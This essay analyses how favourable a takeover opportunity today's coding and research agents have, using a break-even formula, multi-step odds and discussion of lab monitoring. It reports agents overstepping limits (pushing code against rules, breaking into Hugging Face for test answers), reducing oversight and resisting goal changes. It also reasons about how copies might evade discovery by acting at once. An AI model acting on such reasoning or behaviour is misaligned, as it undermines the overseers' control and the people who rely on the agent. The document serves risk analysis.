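# How Good a Takeover Opportunity Do Today's Coding and Research Agents Have?

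## What does it mean to rate an AI deployment as a takeover opportunity?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions as well as producing text. It edits files, runs commands, reads the output and picks the next step. During 2025 and 2026, software companies gave these agents a large share of their programming, and the companies that build the models gave them a growing part of AI research. Some agents have misbehaved, a few badly, but there is no known case of one trying to permanently take control away from people. The absence of known attempts by agents with real permissions may not be enough reason to trust them with more.

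Agents' good behavior is stronger evidence that they are trustworthy when they could have gained more by misbehaving. Suppose a shop owner leaves a cashier alone for an hour with a single coin, and the cashier doesn't take it. The owner can't tell whether the cashier is honest, because a dishonest one who wanted to keep the job would also leave the coin. Now suppose the cashier spends the hour beside a vault, knows it is unlocked, and could be across the border by evening. If the money is still there, the owner has much better evidence of honesty, because a thief would probably have taken it. Leaving a coin alone a thousand times would not be equivalent evidence, because it would show only how the cashier behaves when there is little to steal.

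Rating a deployment as a takeover opportunity means estimating its success odds, p, the probability that the AI's best available route to power would end in takeover. Nobody appears to have published such odds for any deployment now in use, so any number given for one is an illustration.

### Permissions, rogue options and restraint

A deployment is an AI system doing real work with a given set of tools, permissions and supervision. The same model can be used in several deployments at once, and each may warrant a different rating.

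A permission is something that the surrounding software lets the agent do, such as writing to a folder or using a password. An instruction is weaker because the agent can ignore it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, describes its author's daily use of coding agents under a file of rules. One agent twice pushed code to the remote, the copy of a project kept on a server, despite a rule in capital letters forbidding it. Nothing in the software blocked the push, so for the purpose of a rating the agent had permission to do it.

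Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting power that humans cannot take back. An agent that controls a server for a weekend, until engineers wipe the machine, has not achieved takeover. A rogue option is a course of action by which an AI seeks power its developers and users did not intend it to have. Most rogue options would fall far short of takeover even if they worked. An AI shows restraint when it does not take a rogue option that was open to it, whatever the reason. It may have no interest in power, it may have judged the moment poor, or it may never have noticed the option.

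In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover. An act that merely happens to increase its power doesn't count. He also assumes that the choice is rational from the AI's side, which means that the AI sees at least some realistic chance of success, and that its view of its chances is reasonably accurate, though he allows that these assumptions can be relaxed. Such an attempt has several prerequisites: the AI must be able to plan and act on its plans, it must want something that power would help it get, and its circumstances must make the attempt worthwhile. Rating a deployment means assessing those circumstances, which one can do without knowing what the agent wants.

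Much of what agents do wrong is less serious than a takeover attempt. An agent told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a worse case from July 2026, when OpenAI's models cheated on a test of hacking skill by breaking into the database of another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers. That was a serious intrusion, but the models stole only test answers, which would give them no lasting power.

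Sabotage is harder to classify. Transformer describes how a model doing research could fudge numbers, bury inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. It might do so out of hostility but, according to the article, the more likely cause is trying too hard to follow orders. For example, a model that calculates it must keep running to finish its task may start to reduce oversight and prevent updates to itself. On the definitions above, fudging a number to look successful is only misconduct. Weakening oversight is a rogue option even when the model's only aim is to finish the job, because its developers did not intend it to have that freedom.

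### A coding agent in a customer's code

In the most common deployment rated here, a programmer describes a fault or a new feature, and the agent reads the project's code, changes it and runs the tests. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way. Unless the programmer restricts it, the agent can also use the command line to reach much of what the programmer's own account can reach, which may include the internet and any passwords stored in configuration files. It ordinarily can't reach the model's weights, the numbers that define the model, because those stay on the servers of the developer or its hosting partner.

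The first check on an agent is the person who gave it the task. Coding tools commonly ask for permission before they run a command, though users can turn off some or all of these requests. Automatic tests come next, and on a team project a colleague usually reads the change before it is merged into the main copy of the code. How carefully people check varies by customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that Claude Code was working on its own for longer than before, which tends to leave fewer chances for a person to check what the agent is about to do.

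There are many of these deployments. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 found that average use was 20 hours a week. By mid-2026, Claude Code accounted for 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to code) a week, or 4.5% of the total, on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

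### An agent with cluster or cloud credentials

A cluster is a group of linked computers that run large jobs together, and a cloud account lets its holder rent similar machines from a company such as Amazon or Google. Credentials give an agent access to either, so it can start, stop or alter programs on machines other than the one it is working from. With a cloud account, it may also be able to spend the account owner's money on more machines.

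Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a good example. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the programs that teach a model from data. An engineer pointed Claude at the live incident with little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when the company would normally have expected it to take two to three days.

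This kind of work has also become routine at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks to monitor training runs and 35% of tasks to launch them. An agent needs some authority over the machines to launch a training run on them.

The engineer who called the agent in is again the nearest check, but during an outage the engineer is mostly watching whether the jobs recover and may not read each command before it runs. The other checks are the access rules attached to the credentials, logs, spending limits and, some time later, the bill. Credentials vary enormously in what they allow. One key lets its holder only read error logs, while another lets its holder create new users and delete the old ones. People call both "cloud access", but no single rating could fit both.

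### Agents doing research inside an AI laboratory

Agents at the AI companies often have cluster access too, but they also work with the training code and experiments for later models, and with the results researchers use to decide what to build. Transformer notes that internal models increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors, and that researchers running evaluations often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the guardrails of the public ones.

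An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 gives an idea of how much such agents can do by themselves. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. They closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined working time, using roughly $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

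People also make the major decisions in day-to-day work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that humans at OpenAI set the priorities, assess the results and decide whether to deploy a system, and that agents seldom do high-level planning. Anthropic has added a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches points out that safety, security and alignment work is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

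Software does most of the checking below the level of those decisions. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can merge. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic released in September, describes other systems that watch the agents' actions. One inspects actions before the agent carries them out. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or somewhat over 20,000 actions. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination. The 50 or so with the highest priority, roughly one in 2,000 of those flagged, reach a human reviewer. The low rate of blocking is equally consistent with well-behaved agents and with a monitor that misses things.

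Outsiders see less. California, New York and Illinois have laws that mention the internal use of AI models, but Transformer found that none sets a minimum standard for a company's safeguards. Only California's was in force when the article appeared in the summer of 2026. It requires the largest developers to send regular reports to a state office, where a single adviser reviews them, and the reports are not public. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators are not getting an employee's full access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

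The most complete outside investigation so far partly supports him. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks investigating at Anthropic and published the result in November 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

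### How much work agents now do

Anthropic's figures are the most detailed. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share of code Claude writes is a loose measure of how much control it has, since engineers still direct and review the work.

The company's second measure, which comes closer, grades research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt under human supervision. By that standard, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and ran none of it with full autonomy, IT之家 reports. Claude also did the grading. One Claude studied how people and agents carried out a sample of about 15,000 tasks, and a separate Claude judged the level of automation.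 Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that the same release covered more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on the company's internal platform.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports more recent figures from OpenAI. In October 2026 the company's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, 11 times the level of May, and at peak times two thirds of them had four or more agents running at once. OpenAI estimates that between March and October the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It cautions that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose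 to hand over. Agents can also work together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 agents had jointly solved a famous mathematical problem within days.

Counts of this kind measure how often agents come near something of value, not how valuable it is, although thousands of agents that can coordinate may have options that a single agent lacks. How much control people have matters as much, and METR's findings on this are fairly clear for the autumn of 2026. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers were still in control and that most of the gain came from AI assisting them, with "some signs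 that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

Anthropic's own statements are consistent with this. On 10 November, the company told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this finding on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

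## At what odds of success would an attempt pay, from the AI's side?

Whether an attempt to gain power is worth the risk to an AI depends, as with a bet, on the odds of success, what the AI would win, what it would lose and what it would keep by not trying. Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI with a worse chance of beating humanity would also have less motive to try, because what matters is how much it expects to get from conflict compared with cooperation. So most AIs should have some break-even odds of success, p*, below which even an AI that wants power would do better to carry on with its work.

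### What has to be true before the odds matter

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith discusses in more detail the three kinds of prerequisite for such an attempt, which concern the AI's agency, motivation and incentives.

Agency requires an AI's behavior to come from its planning, not just an ability to plan. A language model may write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their predicted effects. The AI must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, and it must think of the rogue option. Sometimes an AI won't consider a rogue option because it would have rejected it anyway, just as many employees have never thought about embezzling. But it may also overlook one that it would have taken. Carlsmith compares this to a sociopath who would feel no guilt about robbing an elderly neighbour but never thinks of it. He finds such an oversight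 less reassuring, because safety then depends on the AI continuing to make that mistake.

On motivation, he adds that the AI must care about an outcome over a long enough period for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers and benefit from them.

In February 2025, Carlsmith thought that agents already planned, followed their plans and pursued outcomes, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to tell whether they considered rogue options or cared about a distant enough future. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, but a longer task doesn't by itself give an agent a goal that outlasts the task.

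Carlsmith thinks people often neglect incentives. They show that power would be useful to the AI and conclude that the AI will seek it, without asking whether going rogue is better overall, by the AI's own standards, than its other options.

### The employee who could steal $10 million

Carlsmith examines the AI's incentives by comparing its best rogue option with its best non-rogue option. His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. If the theft works, she gets about $10 million but has to leave her normal life and live in another country under a new identity. She thinks her chances of success are about even.

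Her decision depends on four attitudes. Her non-rogue satisfaction is how happy she would be to keep doing her job, given how much she likes it and what it pays. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million on those terms, which is presumably less than she would want it as a gift. Her inhibition is how much she dislikes the lying and stealing she would have to do. Her failure aversion is how much she wants to avoid the outcomes in which the theft goes wrong, which range from a hack that fails unnoticed to arrest.

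The same four attitudes apply to an AI, whether or not it feels anything, if "wants" and "dislikes" are shorthand for how its planning ranks outcomes. Its ambition depends on the kind of takeover available. Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, gives the example of a person who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom but could get it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that needed help from other AIs with different goals would probably have to share what it won.

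### The break-even formula

Carlsmith does not turn the comparison into a formula, but a simple one captures most of it. The formula and the numbers here are illustrations, not his. Let N be the value to the AI of carrying on, W the value of success, L the value of trying and failing, and I the inhibition cost, all on the same scale. If the success odds are p, an attempt pays when

pW + (1 − p)L − I > N.

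Rearranging gives p(W − L) > N − L + I. So long as the AI prefers success to failure, its break-even odds are therefore

p* = (N − L + I) / (W − L).

The numerator is what the AI risks by trying, which is how much worse failing would be than carrying on, plus its dislike of the attempt itself. The denominator is how much better success would be than failure. The AI's choice depends on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong.

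The formula counts the inhibition I in full whether or not the attempt succeeds, because the AI would have lied and stolen either way. If the AI minded lying and stealing only when they led to success, its inhibition would hardly deter it from an attempt that was unlikely to succeed.

Suppose the employee values failure at 0 and her present life at 1. If she has even odds of success and no scruples, she gains from the theft only if she values life on the run with $10 million at more than 2. If having to lie and steal makes the attempt worse for her by 0.5, whether or not it succeeds, she has to value life on the run at more than 3.

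The same scale works for an AI. With L = 0 and N = 1, the formula becomes (1 + I)/W, where W is the value of success as a multiple of the value of carrying on.

| The AI | W | I | Break-even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, no inhibition | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Ambitious, some inhibition | 100 | 1 | 2% |
| Easily satisfied, no inhibition | 1.25 | 0 | 80% |
| Easily satisfied, some inhibition | 1.25 | 1 | No odds are enough |
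| Boundless ambition, no inhibition | 1,000,000 | 0 | One in a million |

The easily satisfied AI already gets most of what it wants by doing its job, so it would need to be almost certain of success before it risked that. If it also dislikes lying and stealing, the formula puts the required chance of success at 160%, so an attempt wouldn't be worthwhile even if success were guaranteed. An AI with boundless ambition may attempt a takeover at odds that most people would treat as zero.

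Inhibition does much less to hold back an ambitious AI. An inhibition cost of 1 means the AI minds the lying and stealing as much as it would mind falling from its present position to failure. Yet for the AI with W = 100, this only raises the break-even odds from 1% to 2%. The AI with boundless ambition would need an inhibition cost of about 10,000 to bring its break-even odds up to 1%. A flat refusal to lie or steal would work better, because no prize could outweigh it. Carlsmith describes inhibitions as working somewhat like moral rules.

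Making failure worse also raises the break-even odds. With W at 100 and N at 1, lowering the value of failure from 0 to −9 raises them from 1% to about 9%. Carlsmith lists this among developers' tools but urges great care with it, for ethical and practical reasons. Developers can also reduce the chance of success, make ordinary work more attractive to the AI, or train it to have less ambition and stronger inhibitions. He compares this to preventing crime, where people both make theft difficult and teach children that it is wrong.

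N also includes the value of whatever the AI might do later. An AI that expects a better opportunity next year can do its job in the meantime, and to an observer it would look just like an AI that was content with its work. Suppose the AI with W = 100 thinks it has a one in five chance of later getting an opportunity that is certain to work. Carrying on is then worth about 21 to it instead of 1, so it should turn down any opportunity today with less than about a 21% chance of success.

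All of these cases could arise in the same deployment, with the same tools and supervision, yet their break-even odds range from one in a million to 80% or more. Applying the formula to a real agent requires measuring how much that agent values power, and there is no accepted way to do so.

### An AI that expects replacement

Suppose an AI expects its developer to shut it down or retrain it next month, and ranks this no higher than trying to take over and failing. It then gains nothing by waiting, so N equals L and the break-even odds become I/(W − L). Only inhibition could make this AI decline to try. If it has none, the break-even odds are zero, and an attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success, even if the AI has little ambition. If L = 0, W = 100 and I = 1, the break-even odds are 1%.

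Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that future AIs at least as capable as people will be in about this position by default. Under present law, companies own their AIs. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner has a strong reason to switch off or reprogram even a partly misaligned AI, and the AI has a strong reason to resist. In their model, each side does best by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace.

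They argue that threatening such an AI with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects its owner to turn it off. Their solution is to make keeping the peace more valuable to it. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, they and humans could both profit from long-term trade, which a war would end. They have less faith in a simple right not to be shut down, partly because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable.

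Whether replacement makes carrying on worthless depends on what the AI cares about. An agent that only wants a user's program to work loses nothing if its developer retires it once the program is finished, but an agent with a goal that stretches years ahead may lose a great deal if its successor has a different goal. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals, though in one of these studies the researchers had given the models the goals they were serving.

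Philosophers disagree about how far rationality alone would push an AI to resist changes to its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a perfectly rational AI would do if its desires were drawn at random, and finds that it would be somewhat more likely than chance to choose options that preserve those desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality (taking effective means to one's goals) does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an AI facing retraining has reason to gamble on a takeover only if something else in its motivations makes it mind the change.

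Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) also give a mathematical argument that AIs will tend to avoid shutdown. They proved that, in a certain sense, keeping options open is the better choice for most of the goals an agent could have. If shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere, then avoiding it is better for most goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, tests this reasoning by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, where all it does is something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning implies that most agents would go there. Either this is true, and developers have an easy way to make AIs harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would choose. Thorstad finds the second more plausible, and it does seem odd that an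 AI would care how many harmless states it could move between.

Expecting to be replaced makes an AI dangerous mainly if it has long-range goals and wants them to survive.

### Why the classic argument can skip most of this

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky needed little of this arithmetic to make the classic case for worrying about AI takeover. They had in mind a superintelligent AI with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead over everyone else large enough to let it take complete control of the world. Carlsmith points out that their argument relies on something slightly stronger, that the AI could take over very easily and by many different routes.

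If takeover is very easy, p is close to 1, so (1 − p)L is close to zero and how much the AI dislikes failing hardly matters. If there are also many routes to takeover, I is close to zero, because the AI can look for a route that avoids its inhibitions. For example, an AI with a strong aversion to lying can look for a route that involves no lying, or nothing that it classes as lying. The inequality then reduces to W > N. Many AIs with long-range goals would satisfy this, because control of the world would probably help them at least slightly.

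Bostrom's example of an AI told to make a single paperclip shows how small the benefit of takeover can be. The AI takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made the paperclip. As an invented example, the AI might already be 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, and takeover would make it completely sure. If a paperclip is worth 1 and no paperclip is worth 0, then N is 0.999, W is 1 and L is 0, so the break-even odds of success are 99.9%. Carlsmith notes that the plan looks less appealing if there is even a 1% chance that it will end with the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed. With these numbers, a 1% chance of that is enough to make attempting takeover worse for the AI than not attempting it.

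An AI that cares about several things may not find takeover worthwhile, even if it would be easy and certain to succeed. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the coming week with their family. Taking over the world would make them slightly more sure of the paperclip but would mean a month away from home, so they stay.

Today's agents meet neither condition for the shortcut. People can still switch them off, and nobody appears to claim that one of them could take over with near certainty. An attempt would probably fail, so how the AI views failure matters a great deal. The possible routes are also few and would mostly involve things like hacking and deceiving people, which developers try to train models not to do. Carlsmith thinks fairly imprecise training might be enough here, since it has to block only a few routes. He also suggests that ordinary training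 may leave AIs quite uninterested in a 1% chance of taking over the world if it would require a lot of lying, stealing and murder, but he gives no evidence about particular models.

The shortcut could apply again to a large group of agents if they wanted to take over together and could easily coordinate to do so. But the less their goals had in common, the less each would gain from a takeover.

### When takeover is possible but not worth attempting

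Several critics have argued that an AI might be able to take over and still have no good reason to try. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because even if he were sure to succeed, he wouldn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. He also proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make the first more rational and infinitely many make the second more rational, so we can't predict a takeover attempt from an AI's intelligence alone. He further finds that a rational AI with random desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, which seems to count against long-shot attempts. But developers don't choose an AI's desires at random, so these results apply only loosely to real systems.

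Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. The first is that power would help many agents achieve their goals, which he accepts for things like money. The second is that many agents would therefore pursue power. The takeover argument needs the third, much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that most people find world domination rather unappealing in itself. In terms of the formula, such a person has a large I and a W below N, so no odds of success would make an attempt worthwhile for them.

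To show that language models have similar scruples, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognise an unacceptable plan when someone describes one, but weaker evidence about what an agent will do halfway through a difficult task. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to get test answers could presumably also have explained why that was wrong.

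A reader who replied to Carlsmith's earlier essay put more weight on the lawful alternatives. The reader argued that an AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them. A violent takeover would be more wasteful and risky, and other AIs whose plans it threatened would join the resistance. The reader concluded that takeover could be easy and still yield fewer paperclips than the lawful alternatives. Another reader replied that these drawbacks mean takeover is not so easy. That is a fair reply about the risk of losing a war, which lowers p, but not about the gains from trade, which raise N and would matter even if victory were certain. A third reader expected a misaligned AI to place almost no value on the benign alternatives, because it would share almost no values with people.

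The lawful route is mostly closed to present agents, whatever its merits for future AIs. The companies that made them own them, and Salib and Goldstein note that a contract between a human and an AI is at best unenforceable. An agent can't save up its wages. If carrying on is worth much to an agent, that must be because it values the work or the results.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a formal model and concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He also concludes that this idea may not help much in predicting what an AI will do, partly because one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring.

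### Whether present models weigh bets at all

The formula assumes an AI that weighs outcomes by their probability, and present models may not do this. Carlsmith made roughly this assumption in his earlier essay while calling it very far from obvious. The 2025 essay assumes less. The AI must consider how likely different paths are and give more weight to the likelier ones, but it doesn't need a consistent scale of values. Thorstad also says it "may not be obvious" that artificial agents are well described as optimising goals. A model might correctly calculate an expected value when a user asks for one without basing its own actions on such calculations.

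If so, the formula could be wrong in either direction. A model might pass up an attempt that is worthwhile by the formula, as a person might refuse a one-in-a-million chance at a vast prize because the idea sounds absurd. Or it might attempt something with hopeless odds because a similar step worked in training, or because it is fixated on finishing its task. The formula is least reliable for an AI with boundless ambition, because the AI would have to follow the arithmetic to a conclusion that most people would reject. It is more believable for an AI with moderate ambition and a fair chance of success, which relies less on exact calculation to see that an attempt might be worthwhile.

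## What odds does an ordinary coding agent have?

An AI's break-even odds are useful only when compared with an estimate of its real odds. No AI has ever taken over, so there are no past successes to count. The alternative is to split a takeover into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply. The coding agent in a customer's project is the easiest case to start with, because it has little more than a folder of code, a command line and a user waiting for the result.

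### Five steps to a takeover

If such an agent attempts a takeover, it must first gain access to something beyond the permissions its user gave it, then go unnoticed long enough to use that access. People will probably notice eventually, so some of its gains must remain after engineers end its sessions, change the passwords and repair the code. It must then use what remains to gain lasting resources, such as computers or money, and turn those into enough power that humans can't take back control.

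The success odds are then the product of five probabilities:

p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each of these is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. So p₃ is the chance that an agent survives the response after it has exceeded its permissions and stayed hidden for a while.

The figures below are illustrations for a coding agent in an ordinary company.

| Step | Illustrative odds | Main obstacle |
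|---|---|---|
| Reach beyond its permissions | 50% | Access limits on the user's machine |
| Go unnoticed | 20% | The user, automatic tests and colleagues who review changes |
| Survive the response | 5% | The developer can stop running the model |
| Gain lasting resources | 10% | Machines and money usually have owners who check on them |
| Turn them into decisive power | 0.1% | Governments and armies would still be in human hands |

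Multiplied together, these give odds of one in 2 million.

The first figure is high because the break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can get into systems they have no permission to use. The third is low because the agent has no copy of its own weights, so it stops working when the developer cuts it off. To get past this step, it would need a way to keep running without the developer, or a plan that no longer depended on the agent.

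The first two steps together have a 10% chance of succeeding here, and completing them is enough to cause a lot of ordinary harm. An agent could have good odds of stealing a customer's data and still have almost no chance of a takeover.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Small disagreements about the chance of each step lead to large disagreements about the odds of a takeover, because those odds are the product of all five chances. If each step has a 10% chance, the odds are one in 100,000. If each has a 50% chance, the odds are about 3%, roughly 3,000 times higher. Someone who underestimates each step's chance by a factor of two will underestimate the product by a factor of 32.

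This can easily change whether an AI would take the opportunity. In the earlier example, an ambitious AI with no inhibition had break-even odds of 1%, so it would turn down an opportunity with a one in 100,000 chance of success and take one with a 3% chance. Yet sensible people could easily disagree about whether an agent has a 10% or a 50% chance of going unnoticed.

The way to combine the two sides of such a disagreement is to calculate the overall odds under each view and then average the results. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true figure is 10% at each of five steps or 50% at each. The overall odds are 0.001% in the first case and about 3.1% in the second, which average to about 1.6%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that every step is easy. Averaging the figures for each step first would give 30% per step and overall odds of only about 0.24%, less than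 a sixth as high. A person who is very unsure how capable an agent is should therefore give higher odds than they would get by multiplying their best guesses for each step.

Tests and real incidents provide some evidence about whether agents can exceed their permissions or escape notice, but there is almost none about the last step, because no AI has ever been in a position to try it. Raising that step's probability from 0.1% to 10% in the example would raise the overall probability from one in 2 million to one in 20,000.

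Comparing two deployments is more reliable than estimating the odds for either one. If two coding agents work for similar companies, their chances at the last step are probably similar, so dividing one agent's odds by the other's cancels out that unknown figure. It's therefore possible to be fairly confident that one agent has ten times the opportunity of another with little idea of how large either opportunity is.

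### Why an estimate can be too low or too high

A chain of steps describes one route, and an AI could choose among several. Its odds of success depend on its best route, not the average one. If an agent has ten routes, one with a 1% chance of success and nine with a one in a million chance, the average is about 0.1%. The agent's odds are still 1% because it can choose the best route.

There may also be more than one way to complete a step. If an agent has two independent ways to complete each of five steps, and each way has a 10% chance of working, its odds at each step rise from 10% to 19%. Its odds of completing all five rise from one in 100,000 to about one in 4,000. This assumes that a failed first attempt doesn't expose the agent before it can try the second.

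Estimates are also commonly too low because they ignore the correlation between steps. If an agent has passed the first two steps, it is probably more skilled than a typical agent, or the company's defences are worse than they looked, and either makes the third step more likely. People tend to miss this because they judge each step by imagining a typical agent facing a typical company. Earlier success can also make later steps harder, since an agent that has taken more leaves more for people to notice, but skill and poor security help at nearly every stage.

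Adding the steps missing from the list, however, would lower the total. The five steps leave out, for example, whether the agent can keep to one plan after its session ends and whether rival AIs would side with humans. Three such requirements with a 50% chance each would divide the total by eight. But anyone can make a takeover look impossible by adding steps. People are reluctant to put the chance of anything at 99%, so a list of 20 requirements tends to produce a tiny number even if most are nearly certain.

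Anthropic uses a similar method in words. For each pathway, or route to a later catastrophe, it names the factors that reduce the risk and estimates how strong each one is, according to METR's (2026) review of the company's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also considers how many things a model would have to get right. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic concludes that current models are not capable enough to get them all right. The summary calls this more of a heuristic than an argument, which seems fair. A list of necessary steps shows only that a route can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest step. To know how much lower the odds are, someone still has to estimate the other steps.

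### Many copies of the same agent

The odds for one agent are only part of the picture when the same model is working in hundreds of thousands of projects. Suppose 1,000 copies each make an independent attempt with a one in 100,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 1%.

With 100,000 takeover attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 63%. A copy that does its job without attempting a takeover doesn't count toward the 100,000.

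Real attempts would not be independent, because copies of a model share its abilities and so would tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is good enough for each attempt to have a one in 1,000 chance of success, and otherwise no attempt can work. A single attempt then has a one in 100,000 chance overall, but 1,000 attempts have only about a 0.6% chance of producing a success, compared with about 1% if they were independent. So correlation between attempts makes it less likely that any of them will work, even though correlation between the steps of a single attempt makes that attempt more likely to work.

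Discovery makes a bigger difference, because one failed attempt can alert defenders to all the rest. Suppose copies make attempts one after another, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success and a 1% chance of being discovered, and the developer stops the model everywhere after the first discovery. There would be about 100 attempts on average, so the total chance of a takeover would be about 0.1%, no matter how many more copies were running. If people discovered half of all attempts, the total would be about one in 50,000. As a rough rule, when attempts come one at a time, the total chance is the chance that one attempt succeeds divided by the chance that it is discovered.

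Copies could avoid this by all acting at once, before anyone could respond. That would be hard to arrange, because copies working on separate customers' projects have no ready-made way to agree on a time, and people might notice any messages between them. Copies that shared a goal would have a further reason for caution, since one copy's failed attempt could lead the developer to retrain or withdraw them all. Each copy would be risking the others' future as well as its own, which raises its break-even odds.

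Anthropic's argument about use inside the company relies on discovery. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* explains that the company expects a misaligned model to make several harmful attempts, many of them in places the company monitors, and expects to detect at least one and then prevent the harm. This is also a chain of steps. If each of the four had a 90% chance, the whole defence would work only about 66% of the time. But repeated attempts help the defenders. Even if each attempt had only a 5% chance of detection, they would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one in 100 independent attempts.

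This is least reassuring about an AI that needs to succeed only once and has the patience to wait for a good moment.

### The port of Bun

One large coding job shows how these steps apply in practice. Bun runs code written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year.

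Claude did it in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner set up about 50 automated workflows, in which some copies of Claude wrote code while others reviewed or corrected it. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once, and he was the only engineer supervising them. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a version of Claude that the company had not yet released. But the agents did ordinary coding work on an unusual scale. They translated files, fixed errors and ran tests.

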